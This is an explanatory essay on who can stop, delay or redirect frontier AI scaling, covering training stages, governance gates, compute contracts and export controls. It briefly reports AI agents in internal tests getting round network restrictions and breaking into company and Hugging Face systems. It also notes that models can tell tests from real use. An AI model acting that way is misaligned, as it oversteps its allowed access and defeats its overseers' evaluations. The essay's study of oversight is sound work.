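# Where people can stop or redirect the scaling of AI

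## How a frontier AI model is built and who decides at each stage

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at its time. The best-known families are OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Each new generation has come mostly from scaling, which means using more computing power and data than for the last one and, increasingly, letting AI systems carry out part of the research. The process takes years, from the first contract for chips to the last update of the finished product, and it includes a number of decision points where identifiable people can refuse, delay or change the next step. Some writers believe that these people could stop the process if they chose to, while others regard their approval as a formality.

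A frontier AI model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers (its weights) that turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Training means adjusting the weights repeatedly until the outputs improve. Training and running a model both take compute, the computing power of specialised chips, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimals, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. A leading AI chip of 2023 runs at about 10¹⁵ (a million billion) FLOP/s, so 100,000 of them provide about 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

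### From the first contract to pretraining

Developers secure chips and data centres first, often years before they build the model. They either build their own data centres or rent capacity from a cloud supplier. Companies rarely publish who approved which contract, but in ordinary corporate practice the chief executive negotiates, the board approves commitments of this size, and investors or lenders decide whether to fund them. Cloud suppliers decide how much to build and for whom. Regulators have a say when a site needs a power connection or planning permission, or when chips cross a border under export controls. These people know the prices, delivery dates and power capacity involved, but not what the model will be able to do, because nobody has designed it yet.

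Developers rely on extrapolation when they decide to build larger data centres. Researchers have found that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as compute grows, roughly as L = L₀ + aC⁻ᵇ. Here L is the error, C is the compute, L₀ is the error that would remain however much compute was used, and a and b are constants fitted to past runs. With b = 0.05, a plausible value, ten times the compute cuts the error above L₀ by about 11%. A board that approves a data centre is betting that this trend will continue and that lower error will bring abilities customers will pay for. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also uses the word "betting" for the hundreds of billions of dollars that developers have announced for data centres.

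Before the large run, research teams train many small models at a tiny fraction of the cost, to compare designs and to fit the curve that predicts the large model's error. Other staff collect and clean the training data. They can remove duplicates, private information and examples that contain dangerous knowledge, which is an early chance to change what the model will learn. The research lead usually decides all this without asking the board, since no single experiment costs much. The research lead can then forecast the large model's error fairly well, but it is much harder to foresee which abilities the model will have at that level of error.

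Pretraining is the first and usually the largest training stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. A language model does this by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Bengio and colleagues say the stage occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months, and that acquiring the resources for a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The start of pretraining is the easiest decision point to recognise because someone, normally the chief executive or the research lead, has to reserve all those chips at once and approve the run. A cloud supplier could refuse to provide the capacity, but it would probably have to break a contract to do so.

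During the training run, engineers track the model's error and learn quickly whether it is falling as forecast. They also save copies of the weights at intervals so that they can interrupt training and resume it later. They have only rough tests of the model's eventual abilities, because a freshly pretrained model continues text and is not yet very good at following instructions.

### From reinforcement learning to later updates

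In reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining, developers reward a model for good results on tasks. The reward may come from people who rate the answers or from an automatic check, such as whether code runs. Developers alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specifications. The stage has no natural end, so the research lead and their team heads decide over many meetings when to stop. They know far more about the model than anyone did at the start of pretraining, because they can now give it real work and see what it does.

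This stage has also become more important. Bengio and colleagues found that since January 2025, improvements have increasingly come from training after pretraining and from letting a model compute for longer before it answers. A company that declines to start a new pretraining run can therefore keep making its existing model more capable.

Internal use means running a model inside the company that built it, including for AI research, before or without releasing it. This stage involves the fewest outsiders. The chief executive, the research lead and the security staff decide who may use the model and for what. Customers may not know that the model exists, and a regulator knows only what the company must report or chooses to report. Internal use can be large in scale. In September 2026 OpenAI reported 3.1 workdays of work by AI agents for every human workday. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by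 the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) set this figure beside the chief scientist's call, on the same day, for the industry to slow down. If some of those agents run on unreleased models, the company is already using those models for research before anyone has decided whether to release them.

Release gives people outside the company access to the model. Engineers first build it into a product with a chat window or programming interface, filters that block harmful requests, and software that lets the model use tools. The chief executive normally makes the final decision, with advice from product and safety leads, and in some companies a board committee can object. The company can restrict or withdraw the model later if it keeps the weights (the model's learned numerical values) on its own servers. If it releases them as open weights, anyone can copy and run them, and the company cannot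 recall the copies.

Most leading developers now tie release to a safety framework, a published policy on the severe risks of their models and how they will manage them. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. The frameworks work mainly by setting capability thresholds, levels of ability that call for stated precautions once a model reaches them. A typical threshold is the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. In 2025 several companies added safeguards before release because their tests could not rule out that their models had this ability. Some frameworks also contain a stopping rule, a written commitment to halt or delay development or release under stated conditions. Most frameworks are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of them into law.

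Thresholds depend on measurement, but a dangerous ability can go unnoticed until after release because models can increasingly tell a test from real use. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders have proposed that companies share a simpler measure, and that they favour perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction error. A score of 10 means that the model is as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. A research lead can use small experiments to forecast the score before a large run begins, but two models with the same score can differ a good deal in what they can do, particularly after reinforcement learning.

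After release, the company keeps updating the model by training it on recent data, connecting new tools and fixing faults, all without repeating pretraining. Product managers and research leads make these decisions with better information than is available at any other stage, because they can see what users do with the model. Each change is small, but capabilities can accumulate from one round to the next.

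### Closing the gates, or choosing how to build

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large technological risks, thinks humanity can choose not to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he calls for closing the "gates" to both. By AGI he means a system that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, all at or above the level of the most capable people, and by superintelligence he means a system far beyond that. In his account, companies are racing to capture part of the world's $100 trillion annual output by automating labour, governments fear losing a military advantage, and everyone involved expects to be the best steward of the resulting power.

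Aguirre argues in *How to not build AGI*, the essay's chapter on method, that not building powerful general AI is in one sense easy, because the only known way to build it requires enormous computations. Only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. He would have governments require reports on models above 10²⁵ FLOP, forbid any model whose outputs draw on more than 10²⁷ FLOP in total, and limit the speed at which a model runs to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Running at full speed, 100,000 leading chips of 2023 would reach the 10²⁷ FLOP cap in 116 days. At 40% of rated speed, which is closer to practice, they would take about 290. Chips could enforce such limits themselves if they stopped working without a regularly renewed licence. Strict liability and a licensing system would cover dangerous systems below the cap.

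Aguirre acknowledges that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and that better algorithms could make a cap too loose or irrelevant. He also grants that no party can easily stop alone. Governments would have to stop the companies, and at least the United States and China would have to agree to stop themselves. So when he writes that humanity can decide, he means states acting together, and he is counting on them more than on the chief executives who approve training runs.

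Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also starts from choice but reaches a different conclusion. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the risks of AI are not fixed but depend heavily on what builders and the societies that govern them choose to do: how carefully they train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks a careful leading company can pull its rivals towards better practice, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. He calls stopping AI development altogether infeasible and undesirable, though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. He wants instead to pace development by slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. This position is convenient for the head of a company that sells frontier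 models. That does not make it wrong, but it is a reason to look at what Anthropic has given up as well as what he has written.

### The view that nobody can stop

The opposing view, that someone else will build it anyway, is more often a passing remark than a worked-out theory, but it deserves a fuller statement. The first argument for it is rivalry. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei writes that the gap between American frontier companies seldom exceeds a few months, and that their lead over Chinese models is seldom longer than six to twelve. With margins this small, if one company refuses a step, another will take it at nearly the same time. A conscientious chief executive may even conclude that refusing makes matters worse. Amodei himself acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) the danger that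 holding back simply leaves AI to authoritarian powers.

Financial commitments also create pressure to keep scaling. Long contracts can oblige a company to pay for capacity whether or not it uses it, chips lose value within a few years, and investors have put in their funds because they expect revenue from models that do not yet exist. These pressures remain even if a company ignores past spending, as an economist would advise, because a good part of the money has yet to be paid or earned. The pressure continues once a model is finished. Aguirre, who wants to stop the process, agrees with the fatalists that once someone has developed a system at great cost, there will be enormous pressure to use it.

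The most awkward part of the argument may be that development proceeds in small steps. No meeting is ever asked to decide whether to build superintelligence. A research lead decides whether to try a new reward, a security team decides whether fifty more colleagues may use the model, and a product manager decides whether to connect one more tool. Each step looks modest compared with the one before, so people who would refuse to build superintelligence can approve every step toward it. By the time the danger is clear, the model exists and the company depends on it. On this view, a chief executive has only formal power to refuse, because one who used it for long would lose staff, then funding, and then the job to a successor who would approve the work.

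Executives' conduct lends this some support. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, talked to staff about a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, thought that competitors might find it hard to agree. In November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued for shared rules so that cautious companies would not fall behind, and wrote that OpenAI's own pause had come "at a real competitive cost", as Constantin reports.

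Still, a company can choose to accept the disadvantage of holding back, and one that cites competition as a reason not to has an interest in others believing it. Competition is a good reason to doubt that one company's restraint will be enough, but it is a weak objection to government rules that bind all the competitors at once.

### Halting, delaying and redirecting

People disagree partly because they use "stop" to mean different things. Halting means ending a line of development with no plan to resume it, as Aguirre's cap would do for every system above a certain size. Delaying means taking the same step later, as Anthropic did when it moved its next pretraining run from November 2026 to January 2027. Redirecting means continuing to work, but towards something else or under other conditions. When Anthropic announced its delay, it also moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams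 that advance its models to projects that included alignment, the work of making a model reliably do what people intend (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Aguirre wants redirection on a far larger scale. In *Engineering the future*, a later chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, he describes an industry that puts its resources into "Tool AI", systems that lack at least one of the three properties of AGI or stay under guaranteed human control.

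One decision can do several of these things at once. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI both paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety in August 2026. A decision can also affect a company and the world differently. If a company with a three-month lead halts for good and its nearest rival keeps its pace, the rival reaches the same level three months later, so the company's permanent halt is only a three-month delay for the world. A delay within a single company can also shrink if researchers use the waiting time to improve their methods and the later run goes faster. When a company announces a halt, observers can't yet distinguish it from a delay with no end date.

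For these reasons, a chief executive's statement that the company could stop is weak evidence, as is a critic's statement that it never would. Better evidence is a record of who has refused what, when, and for how long. The timing matters because a refusal in the week before pretraining, with the machines reserved and rivals a few months behind, tells us more about human control than a refusal to build something nobody had yet paid for.

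## How to test whether a decision point is real

A company can put an approval meeting into its process without giving anyone at the meeting the power to refuse. A decision point is real only if identifiable people could say no there and their refusal would change what happens next. Seven questions help to find out:

1. Who decides?
2. Can they refuse without someone overruling them?
3. Do they have the relevant facts in time?
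4. Did someone fix the criterion beforehand?
5. What happens if nobody acts?
6. What does refusal cost?
7. Can an outsider see that a refusal held?

No single source sets out this list, which draws on the management of new products, psychological research into failing investments, and *Who Can Say No?* by Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), a paper about control in AI companies. The answers can't be added up into a score, because a company could do well on six of the questions and still have no real decision point if its chief executive reverses every refusal.

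### What product developers know about gates

Manufacturers have long had trouble with approvals that nobody ever withholds. Robert Cooper, a management scholar, developed the stage-gate method for taking a new product from idea to launch. It divides the work into stages and requires a go-or-kill meeting, called a gate, before each one. At each gate, senior managers called gatekeepers review the latest information. They can commit money and people to the next stage, approve the project on conditions, send it back for missing work, put it on hold, or end it.

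In practice, managers rarely kill projects. In an article on overcrowded development pipelines, Cooper writes that in many firms he has investigated, nobody meant to end a project once it was under way, so after the first approval the gates became progress meetings. He blames office politics, pressure from executives, enthusiasm, money already spent and, in some firms, the lack of a procedure for killing a project. He gives no count of kills, so this is an experienced consultant's impression.

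*Best Practices in the Idea-to-Launch Process and Its Governance* (Cooper and Edgett, 2012) analyses a 2011 survey of 211 businesses with median sales of $1 billion. In about half of the businesses, gate meetings served mainly as briefings and did not produce decisions. Respondents also rated their own new products from 0 to 10 on productivity, sales and profit, and the researchers classed 12.9% of the businesses as best performers and 17.4% as worst. Of the best performers, 85% had written go-or-kill criteria for each gate, compared with a quarter of the worst.

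The comparison between the best and worst businesses is weaker than it looks. The best group has fewer than 30 businesses, respondents judged their own results, and a successful company may have more time for orderly meetings. Cooper and Edgett also lead the institute that owns the Stage-Gate trademark. The figure for meetings without decisions is more credible, since managers had little reason to make their own companies look worse than they were.

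*New Product Governance in a Time-Compressed World*, from the product developers' association PDMA, argues that gates should now do more to speed up learning than to perfect investment decisions, because AI lets firms build and test prototypes in days. That makes sense for products whose failures cost little and are easy to undo, but it is a poor guide where one bad approval can do lasting damage.

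### Authority, facts and criteria

A real decision point should have a named decision-maker. In the 2011 survey, 70.8% of businesses had designated gatekeepers, but absent gatekeepers and cancelled meetings were common in about half of all the businesses surveyed. A committee can also fail less visibly if each member assumes that another has checked the difficult part. Or the named person may be approving something that a superior has already promised to customers, in which case the decision was made earlier and elsewhere.

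Almost everyone in an organisation has a superior, so the power to refuse is rarely absolute. The strength of a refusal depends on who can overrule it, how quickly, and whether they have to put their own name to the decision. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes that in a project run by the US government any member of the technical staff could halt a training run at once. Keeping it halted would require approval from increasingly senior people, and finally from the board. A junior engineer could therefore delay the run by a few hours but could not stop the project. The proposal is partly modelled on the cord that any worker can pull to stop a Toyota production line. Informal pressure to reconsider can also overturn a refusal, as it did the night before the space shuttle Challenger was launched in 1986.

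Someone with full authority can still lack the facts needed to decide. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got round network restrictions and broke into parts of the company's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until after an audit in July. For about two months, the people who could have stopped the tests did not know they had a reason to. Too much paperwork can leave decision-makers just as uninformed. Ethicon Endo-Surgery, a part of Johnson & Johnson, cut its gate documents from 90 pages to fewer than five and expected gatekeepers to arrive knowing the project. This was sensible, because only 37.3% of the businesses that Cooper and Edgett surveyed said their gatekeepers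 generally contributed anything of high quality.

People who choose the pass mark after seeing the result can usually find one that the project passes. Medical researchers guard against this by registering before a trial what will count as success, and a stopping rule in an AI company's safety framework has the same purpose. But a criterion set in advance may measure the wrong thing. Cooper describes firms in which a project that is on schedule and within budget continues even when its business case has collapsed. A company can also write the criterion so narrowly that nothing will trigger it, or let the people it binds change it.

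### Defaults, costs and proof

A simple way to find the default is to imagine that someone cancels the meeting. If work continues the next morning, the default is to proceed, and refusing means interrupting people who are already working. Hastings-Woodhouse would reverse this default. Her design has checkpoints before pretraining, after it, before internal use, and whenever the model is to receive new permissions. At each one, the technical team has to present evidence that continuing is safe and the board has to approve by a supermajority, so an absent or divided board stops the project. Her design fails if the company lets work continue "provisionally" while the board decides.

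Refusing can mean losing money, time, a lead over rivals or a career. People may also find it harder to stop something they started themselves. Barry Staw, who studies behaviour in organisations, tested this in 1976 with a business exercise. Some participants chose which of two product lines would get extra funds, while others read that somebody else had chosen. They all then learned how both lines had done over the next five years and divided another $20 million between the two. Participants put far more into a failing line if they had chosen it themselves, a tendency now known as escalation of commitment.

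The finding has not held up well. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, repeated the exercise with 365 people, about 50% more than Staw had, and found no escalation. Participants gave more money to whichever line was doing better. The replication omitted a step in which Staw's participants briefly justified their first choice in writing, which may matter if people persist to stay consistent with what they have said. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists this failure and one mixed result for Staw's paper, *Knee-deep in the big muddy*. The preregistered *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support. So the evidence doesn't show that an executive who approved the first stage is unable to refuse the second. Having someone else make the second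 decision is still a reasonable precaution, and usually an easy one.

Other people's opinions may be the bigger obstacle to stopping. Umphres (2020) reports four experiments and a replication with 2,754 US adults, who rated people choosing whether to persist or stop. After an earlier investment, participants rated those who persisted as more competent, warmer and more confident than those who stopped. Without an earlier investment, the pattern reversed. Someone who ends a large project can lose standing even when ending it is the right decision, so a company that wants honest refusals has to protect the people who make them.

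Finally, a refusal has to last, and outsiders should be able to check that it has. A team can restart a cancelled project under another name, especially if it has kept its staff and budget. Outsiders can check a refusal to release a product fairly easily, because they can see whether the product appears. A refusal to do something in private, such as train a model, is much harder to check unless an independent person can inspect records of how the company uses its computers.

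### Control as something organisations give away

*Who Can Say No?* came out in October 2026, a month after the heads of the leading AI companies said publicly that progress was too fast and that none of them could slow it alone. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept this and examine the institutions around the companies. In their view, organisations give control to AI rather than having AI take it from them. They do this one delegation at a time, until nobody is in a position to say no.

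The paper separates technical control from institutional control. Technical control means that someone can monitor, constrain or stop an AI system. Institutional control means that identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that this should be done, and are held accountable if they fail to. A company may be able to shut a system down but have nobody with the authority to order it. The paper argues that companies currently build the systems and make the decisions, while outside evaluators can examine and warn but no outsider can stop anything.

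Under this proposal, every company that builds or uses frontier AI would say publicly who inside the company can reject a decision and who is accountable for approving it. It would also say who outside the company checks the decision, what they can do if they disagree, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. Each answer must include a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop that has been used or independently tested. If no stop has been used or tested, the company must say so.

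The first of three measures is a record of each important decision, which the company writes before acting and which names who decided and who objected. The second is a supervisor inside the company who can stop a short list of actions, and whom the company does not pay and cannot dismiss. The third is a pair of published times for each new generation of model: how long it took to build, and how long an independent team needed to complete a review whose scope was set in advance. The proposal does not treat any particular ratio of the two times as a danger line. Its concern is "review debt", which builds up when a company starts the next generation before it has dealt with the open findings from the last.

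A company could publish the names, the times and its own rules next week without asking its rivals. A contract would have to give the supervisor the power to stop things, and the authors think only law would make that power last. Even legal powers can go unused, as their main example shows. Switzerland's financial supervisor worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023.

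One argument for a company to volunteer for this is that hospitals, banks and ministries can use AI only as fast as they can defend the resulting decisions, so they will prefer a supplier that can show who checked the system. The argument depends on buyers, insurers and investors actually asking. If they don't, the first company to publish does the work and gains nothing.

The definition of control is the best part of the paper, but the case for the measures is weaker. That case rests largely on fifty older safeguards, from football referees to quarantine, almost all of which, the paper observes, began as one small rule. But its authors chose the fifty themselves, and small rules that came to nothing would be unlikely to make such a list. The paper also recognises that naming people can make them timid, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by turning away the sickest patients. To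 prevent this, it proposes judging people by how they decided rather than by how things turned out, which is fair to them but may not make stopping any more likely. FORRT's entry on *Deescalation strategies*, a study of ways to curb escalation, lists one attempt, in 2021, to replicate the effects of judging people by process or by outcome, and it failed. Three of the paper's four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review.

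A larger gap is that the paper does not recommend that anyone slow down, and a company could answer all three questions well without changing what it does. The answers would show who could have refused, which is useful to know, but that person might still approve everything.

### What twenty approvals prove

Suppose a committee has considered 20 proposals and approved them all. If it refuses each proposal with the same probability p, independently of the others, the chance of 20 approvals is (1 − p)²⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 0.14. A committee that refused more than about 14% of proposals would produce this record less than one time in twenty, so 14% is the 95% upper confidence bound on the refusal rate.

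A record of 20 straight approvals rules out a committee that refuses a third of the cases it reviews, but not one that refuses a tenth, which would still approve 20 in a row about 12% of the time. Shorter records are very weak evidence, since after five approvals the upper bound on the refusal rate is 45%. Lowering that bound to 3% takes about 100 approvals without a refusal, and no AI company has released anything like 100 frontier models.

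The assumptions also make the record look more informative than it is. If 18 of the 20 proposals were routine updates, only the other two show anything about how the committee treats a hard case. With two approvals, the bound is 78%. The rate is also unlikely to stay constant, because a committee that was strict when the company was small may become lenient once billions of dollars depend on the answer.

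Even a long record without refusals would not show that a decision point has no effect. Suppose that 30 teams start to prepare proposals, ten give up when they read the criteria, and the committee approves the other 20. The minutes contain no refusals, yet the prospect of the meeting has ended a third of the projects. To tell a deterrent from a formality, an investigator needs the drafts, the withdrawals and the changes that teams made after someone objected. Rosenbacke and colleagues think that the number of decisions changed after a challenge is a better measure of control than the number of stops. A high number of stops may mean that people are letting too many weak proposals through at earlier stages.

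The outcomes of approved projects are also evidence. Cooper cites an estimate that only one in four projects that enter full development becomes a commercial success. If a committee approves 20 out of 20 projects and 15 of them fail, it is doing little to select the ones likely to succeed, though nobody could have foreseen every failure. A company can also run a drill by submitting a deliberately flawed proposal to see whether anyone stops it. This tests whether people notice the flaw and know the procedure, but it can't show what they would do with a year's revenue at stake.

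### A practice run on a product launch

One of Cooper's examples, a year-long development called Project Delta, is useful for practice. He tracks it with a productivity index, which is the project's expected value divided by the person-days of work remaining. Delta starts at $16,700 per person-day, about what a project would have with an expected value of $10 million and 600 person-days of work left. Around month seven, customers are lukewarm about the prototypes, the work takes longer than planned, and the index falls, so the company calls an immediate go-or-kill meeting.

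Suppose Delta is a cordless vacuum cleaner, it was not cancelled at the meeting, and the launch decision is due in month twelve. These details and the rest are invented.

The company's chart names the head of the household division as the decider, and the chief executive can overrule her only in writing. The one apparent weakness in this arrangement is that the sales director has already promised the product to two retail chains. The missing facts are a bigger problem, because the final battery tests will finish two weeks after the launch meeting. The criterion, written down from the start, required an expected value of at least $3 million and no open safety fault. After the bad news in month seven, managers lowered the figure to $1 million. The safety condition still stands, but nobody can tell whether Delta meets it without the test results.

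If nobody acts, the factory order goes out automatically on 1 March. The cost of refusing looks very high by the company's own measure. Delta is now worth only $1 million, but just 20 person-days of work remain, so the index is $50,000 per person-day, three times what it was at the start. This calculation is correct and rational, since the money already spent is gone whatever the company decides, but it makes almost any project look worth finishing near the end. The index would also leave out the cost of a recall unless someone had included that risk in the expected value. Outside the company, retailers would notice at once if no vacuum cleaners arrived, but they could not tell a cancellation from a delay.

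The division head could refuse, but she would have to do so without the battery results, after the company had already made a promise to customers and started a factory order. The stronger decision point was the week before the sales director spoke to the retailers. The company can still improve the launch meeting by holding it two weeks later and requiring the division head's signature before the factory order goes out.

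## Buying chips and building data centres

AI developers make their largest financial commitments when they order chips, rent buildings and borrow to pay for them. This is also the most physical stage of AI development. An engineer can copy software in minutes, but chips have to be made in a factory, shipped across borders and installed in a building with enough electricity to run them. Several people outside the company can refuse to supply something it needs, and neighbours can see whether the building is under construction.

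### Few suppliers and long waits

Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips. Google, Amazon and AMD design most of the others that American developers use, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of these chips. TSMC depends on ASML, a Dutch company that is the only maker of the machines for printing the finest circuits. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) puts the number of highly advanced chip factories in the dozens. That is few enough for inspectors to visit them all, which would be impossible for the offices where people write AI software.

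The wait for computing capacity is long. Anthropic signed a computing contract with Microsoft in November 2025 and began paying a year later. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* lists a twenty-year lease on about 401 megawatts of capacity at a campus in Kentucky. The operator, TeraWulf, will deliver that capacity in stages across 2027 and 2028. At a conference in December 2025, Amodei said that Anthropic has to arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue the capacity will bring. It loses customers to competitors if it orders too little and can't pay if it orders too much. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), he said the company plans around growth near the 10th percentile, a level it expects to beat about nine times in ten.

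### From the chip order to the permit

The chip order comes first, usually as a purchase commitment. *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026), from the newsletter Second Order, describes this as a signed promise to pay for equipment not yet delivered. The commitment stays off the buyer's balance sheet until delivery. The cost of cancelling depends on the contract and the market. While chips are scarce, a supplier can sell the chips from a cancelled order to another customer, so it has less reason to insist on full payment, though a chip made to one customer's design is harder to resell.

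A developer that rents from a cloud supplier signs a multi-year contract for capacity. Anthropic had to describe its contracts when it filed to go public. The terms below for Google, Amazon and Microsoft come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), and those for SpaceX come from Cape Fear Advisors.

| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Period | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
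| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic pays the difference if it spends less |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only a serious breach that Amazon fails to repair; otherwise Anthropic pays any shortfall |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | A breach by Microsoft, or any block of capacity it has not delivered |
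| SpaceX (agreement in its own prospectus) | $1.25 billion a month | To May 2029 | Either side, on 90 days' notice |

Leaving the SpaceX agreement would cost Anthropic about $3.75 billion in payments during the notice period. Leaving the Amazon agreement without cause would cost it whatever remained of $110 billion. SpaceX, which has its own AI business, could also end its agreement and take the capacity back in three months. Anthropic has signed further deals with SpaceX, for up to $120.5 billion in all through 2029, and the short notice period may not apply to every one of them.

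Investors and lenders can refuse before they hand over the money, but some of Anthropic's lenders are also its suppliers. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) lists potential financing of $42 billion from the chip company Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Broadcom's notes cover Anthropic's chip rent at 9% interest, which is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash as it accrues (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). At that rate, a debt of $42 billion would grow to about $65 billion in five years. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. These arrangements let Anthropic grow faster than its cash would allow, and they give the suppliers a strong interest in its continued growth.

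Land is often the cheapest item, and a developer can pay for an option on a site and give it up if the project fails. Anthropic mostly leaves this stage to others. Under its Anthropic Direct programme, outside partners will secure the property, power and facilities and run the data centres, and Anthropic will pay $125.2 billion in rent over five years. So the people who negotiate with landowners and electricity companies often work for a firm the public does not associate with AI.

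Power is harder to find, because the electricity company needs enough generating capacity and may have to build new lines. A large connection can therefore take several years, and some developers install their own gas turbines to avoid the wait. Many electricity companies are legally obliged to serve customers who pay for the connection, so they can usually delay a project more easily than refuse it.

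Finally, a local authority has to permit the building. A refusal costs little if nobody has started work. Once the developer has a valid permit and has spent heavily on construction, it may have a legal right to finish.

### What the commitments of late 2026 settle

Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending by the end of October 2026, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). The total includes $1.3 trillion of leases that have not started and $1.9 trillion of other orders. Alphabet had committed more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier, and Meta more than $800 billion.

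The total needs to be read with care because some leases run for 30 years, the companies count commitments differently, and part of the money is for other things, such as films and programmes. It also overlaps with AI developers' commitments. When Google orders chips for a data centre and Anthropic agrees to rent them, both companies report a commitment for the same chips.

Anthropic disclosed $895.4 billion of commitments on 2 November and raised the figure to $900.9 billion eight days later. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the earlier total, about 24%, is in agreements that can still be terminated or that depend on conditions. A supplier may, for instance, have to find financing, a site or regulatory approval before the contract takes effect. Of the $69.8 billion due in the following twelve months, only $4.3 billion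 was in such agreements. Anthropic can therefore cut its planned spending for the 2030s far more easily than its spending for 2027.

The contracts oblige Anthropic to pay for computers, but the reported terms do not oblige it to train new models on them. Anthropic also postponed a pretraining run while the contracts were in force. *Who Can Say No?*, by Rosenbacke and colleagues, therefore makes such contracts sound stricter than they are. It argues that financial commitments will keep the companies from slowing down, because investors have bet on speed and nobody can take back what is already built.

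Most AI chips can train a model or run one for customers. Forlini describes software that Anthropic spent years building to move work between chips from Google, Amazon, Nvidia and AMD. Switching chips from training to serving customers is generally easier than the reverse, because a large training run needs very fast connections between all its chips and most customer requests don't.

There might not be enough customers to use all the computing capacity. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development and $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026. To use all of that capacity for customers, it would have had to serve about five times as much work. Its revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, and at that rate a fivefold increase takes about a year. But many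 of its customers can leave with little or no notice, and may do so if a rival keeps training and offers a better model.

Anthropic could also leave some of the machines idle for a while. It held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, nearly twice the commitments falling due over the next year, though it must also pay salaries and other bills. A pause of several months would be expensive but possible. A permanent halt to training would be much harder to afford unless the existing models kept earning enough to cover contracts that run into the 2030s and, in some cases, to 2045.

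A company that has ordered chips can still decide against another training run, but it saves much less money than it would have before the order, because it still owes most of the price of the chips. The run may then look like the best way to earn that money back.

### Export controls and their reversals

The US government has made the largest attempt so far to deny AI developers computing power. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China chips that exceeded set limits on computing speed and on the speed of data exchange between chips. Nvidia then designed the H800, which exchanged data slowly enough to be sold without a licence. The department extended the rules to cover the H800 a year later, but Chinese companies had already bought many of them. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model, released in December 2024.

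The US government has since tightened and loosened the controls several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited chip sales to most of the world, and the Trump administration withdrew it in May, days before companies had to comply. In April 2025 the Trump administration required licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China after the 2023 rules. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use. About three months later the administration said it would grant the licences, and in August it agreed to allow sales in return for 15% of the revenue. In December President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the much stronger H200, with 25% going to the US government. By then Chinese officials had also begun to resist sales, by discouraging their own companies from buying the H20.

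These were real refusals, since Nvidia lost sales and Chinese developers had to work with fewer and weaker chips. Their effect on the world's computing capacity is less clear. As long as demand exceeds supply, TSMC can use the factory time for other customers, and chips that do not go to China can go to data centres in Texas or Malaysia. Chinese companies can also rent computers abroad, buy from smugglers or use domestic chips from Huawei.

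The controls seem to delay China more than they stop it. Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones is consistent with this, but the gap also has other causes, including differences in money and experience. Refusals can also be brief. The same administration blocked sales of the H20 and then dropped the block within a few months, though the chip's capabilities had not changed.

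### Towns that voted no

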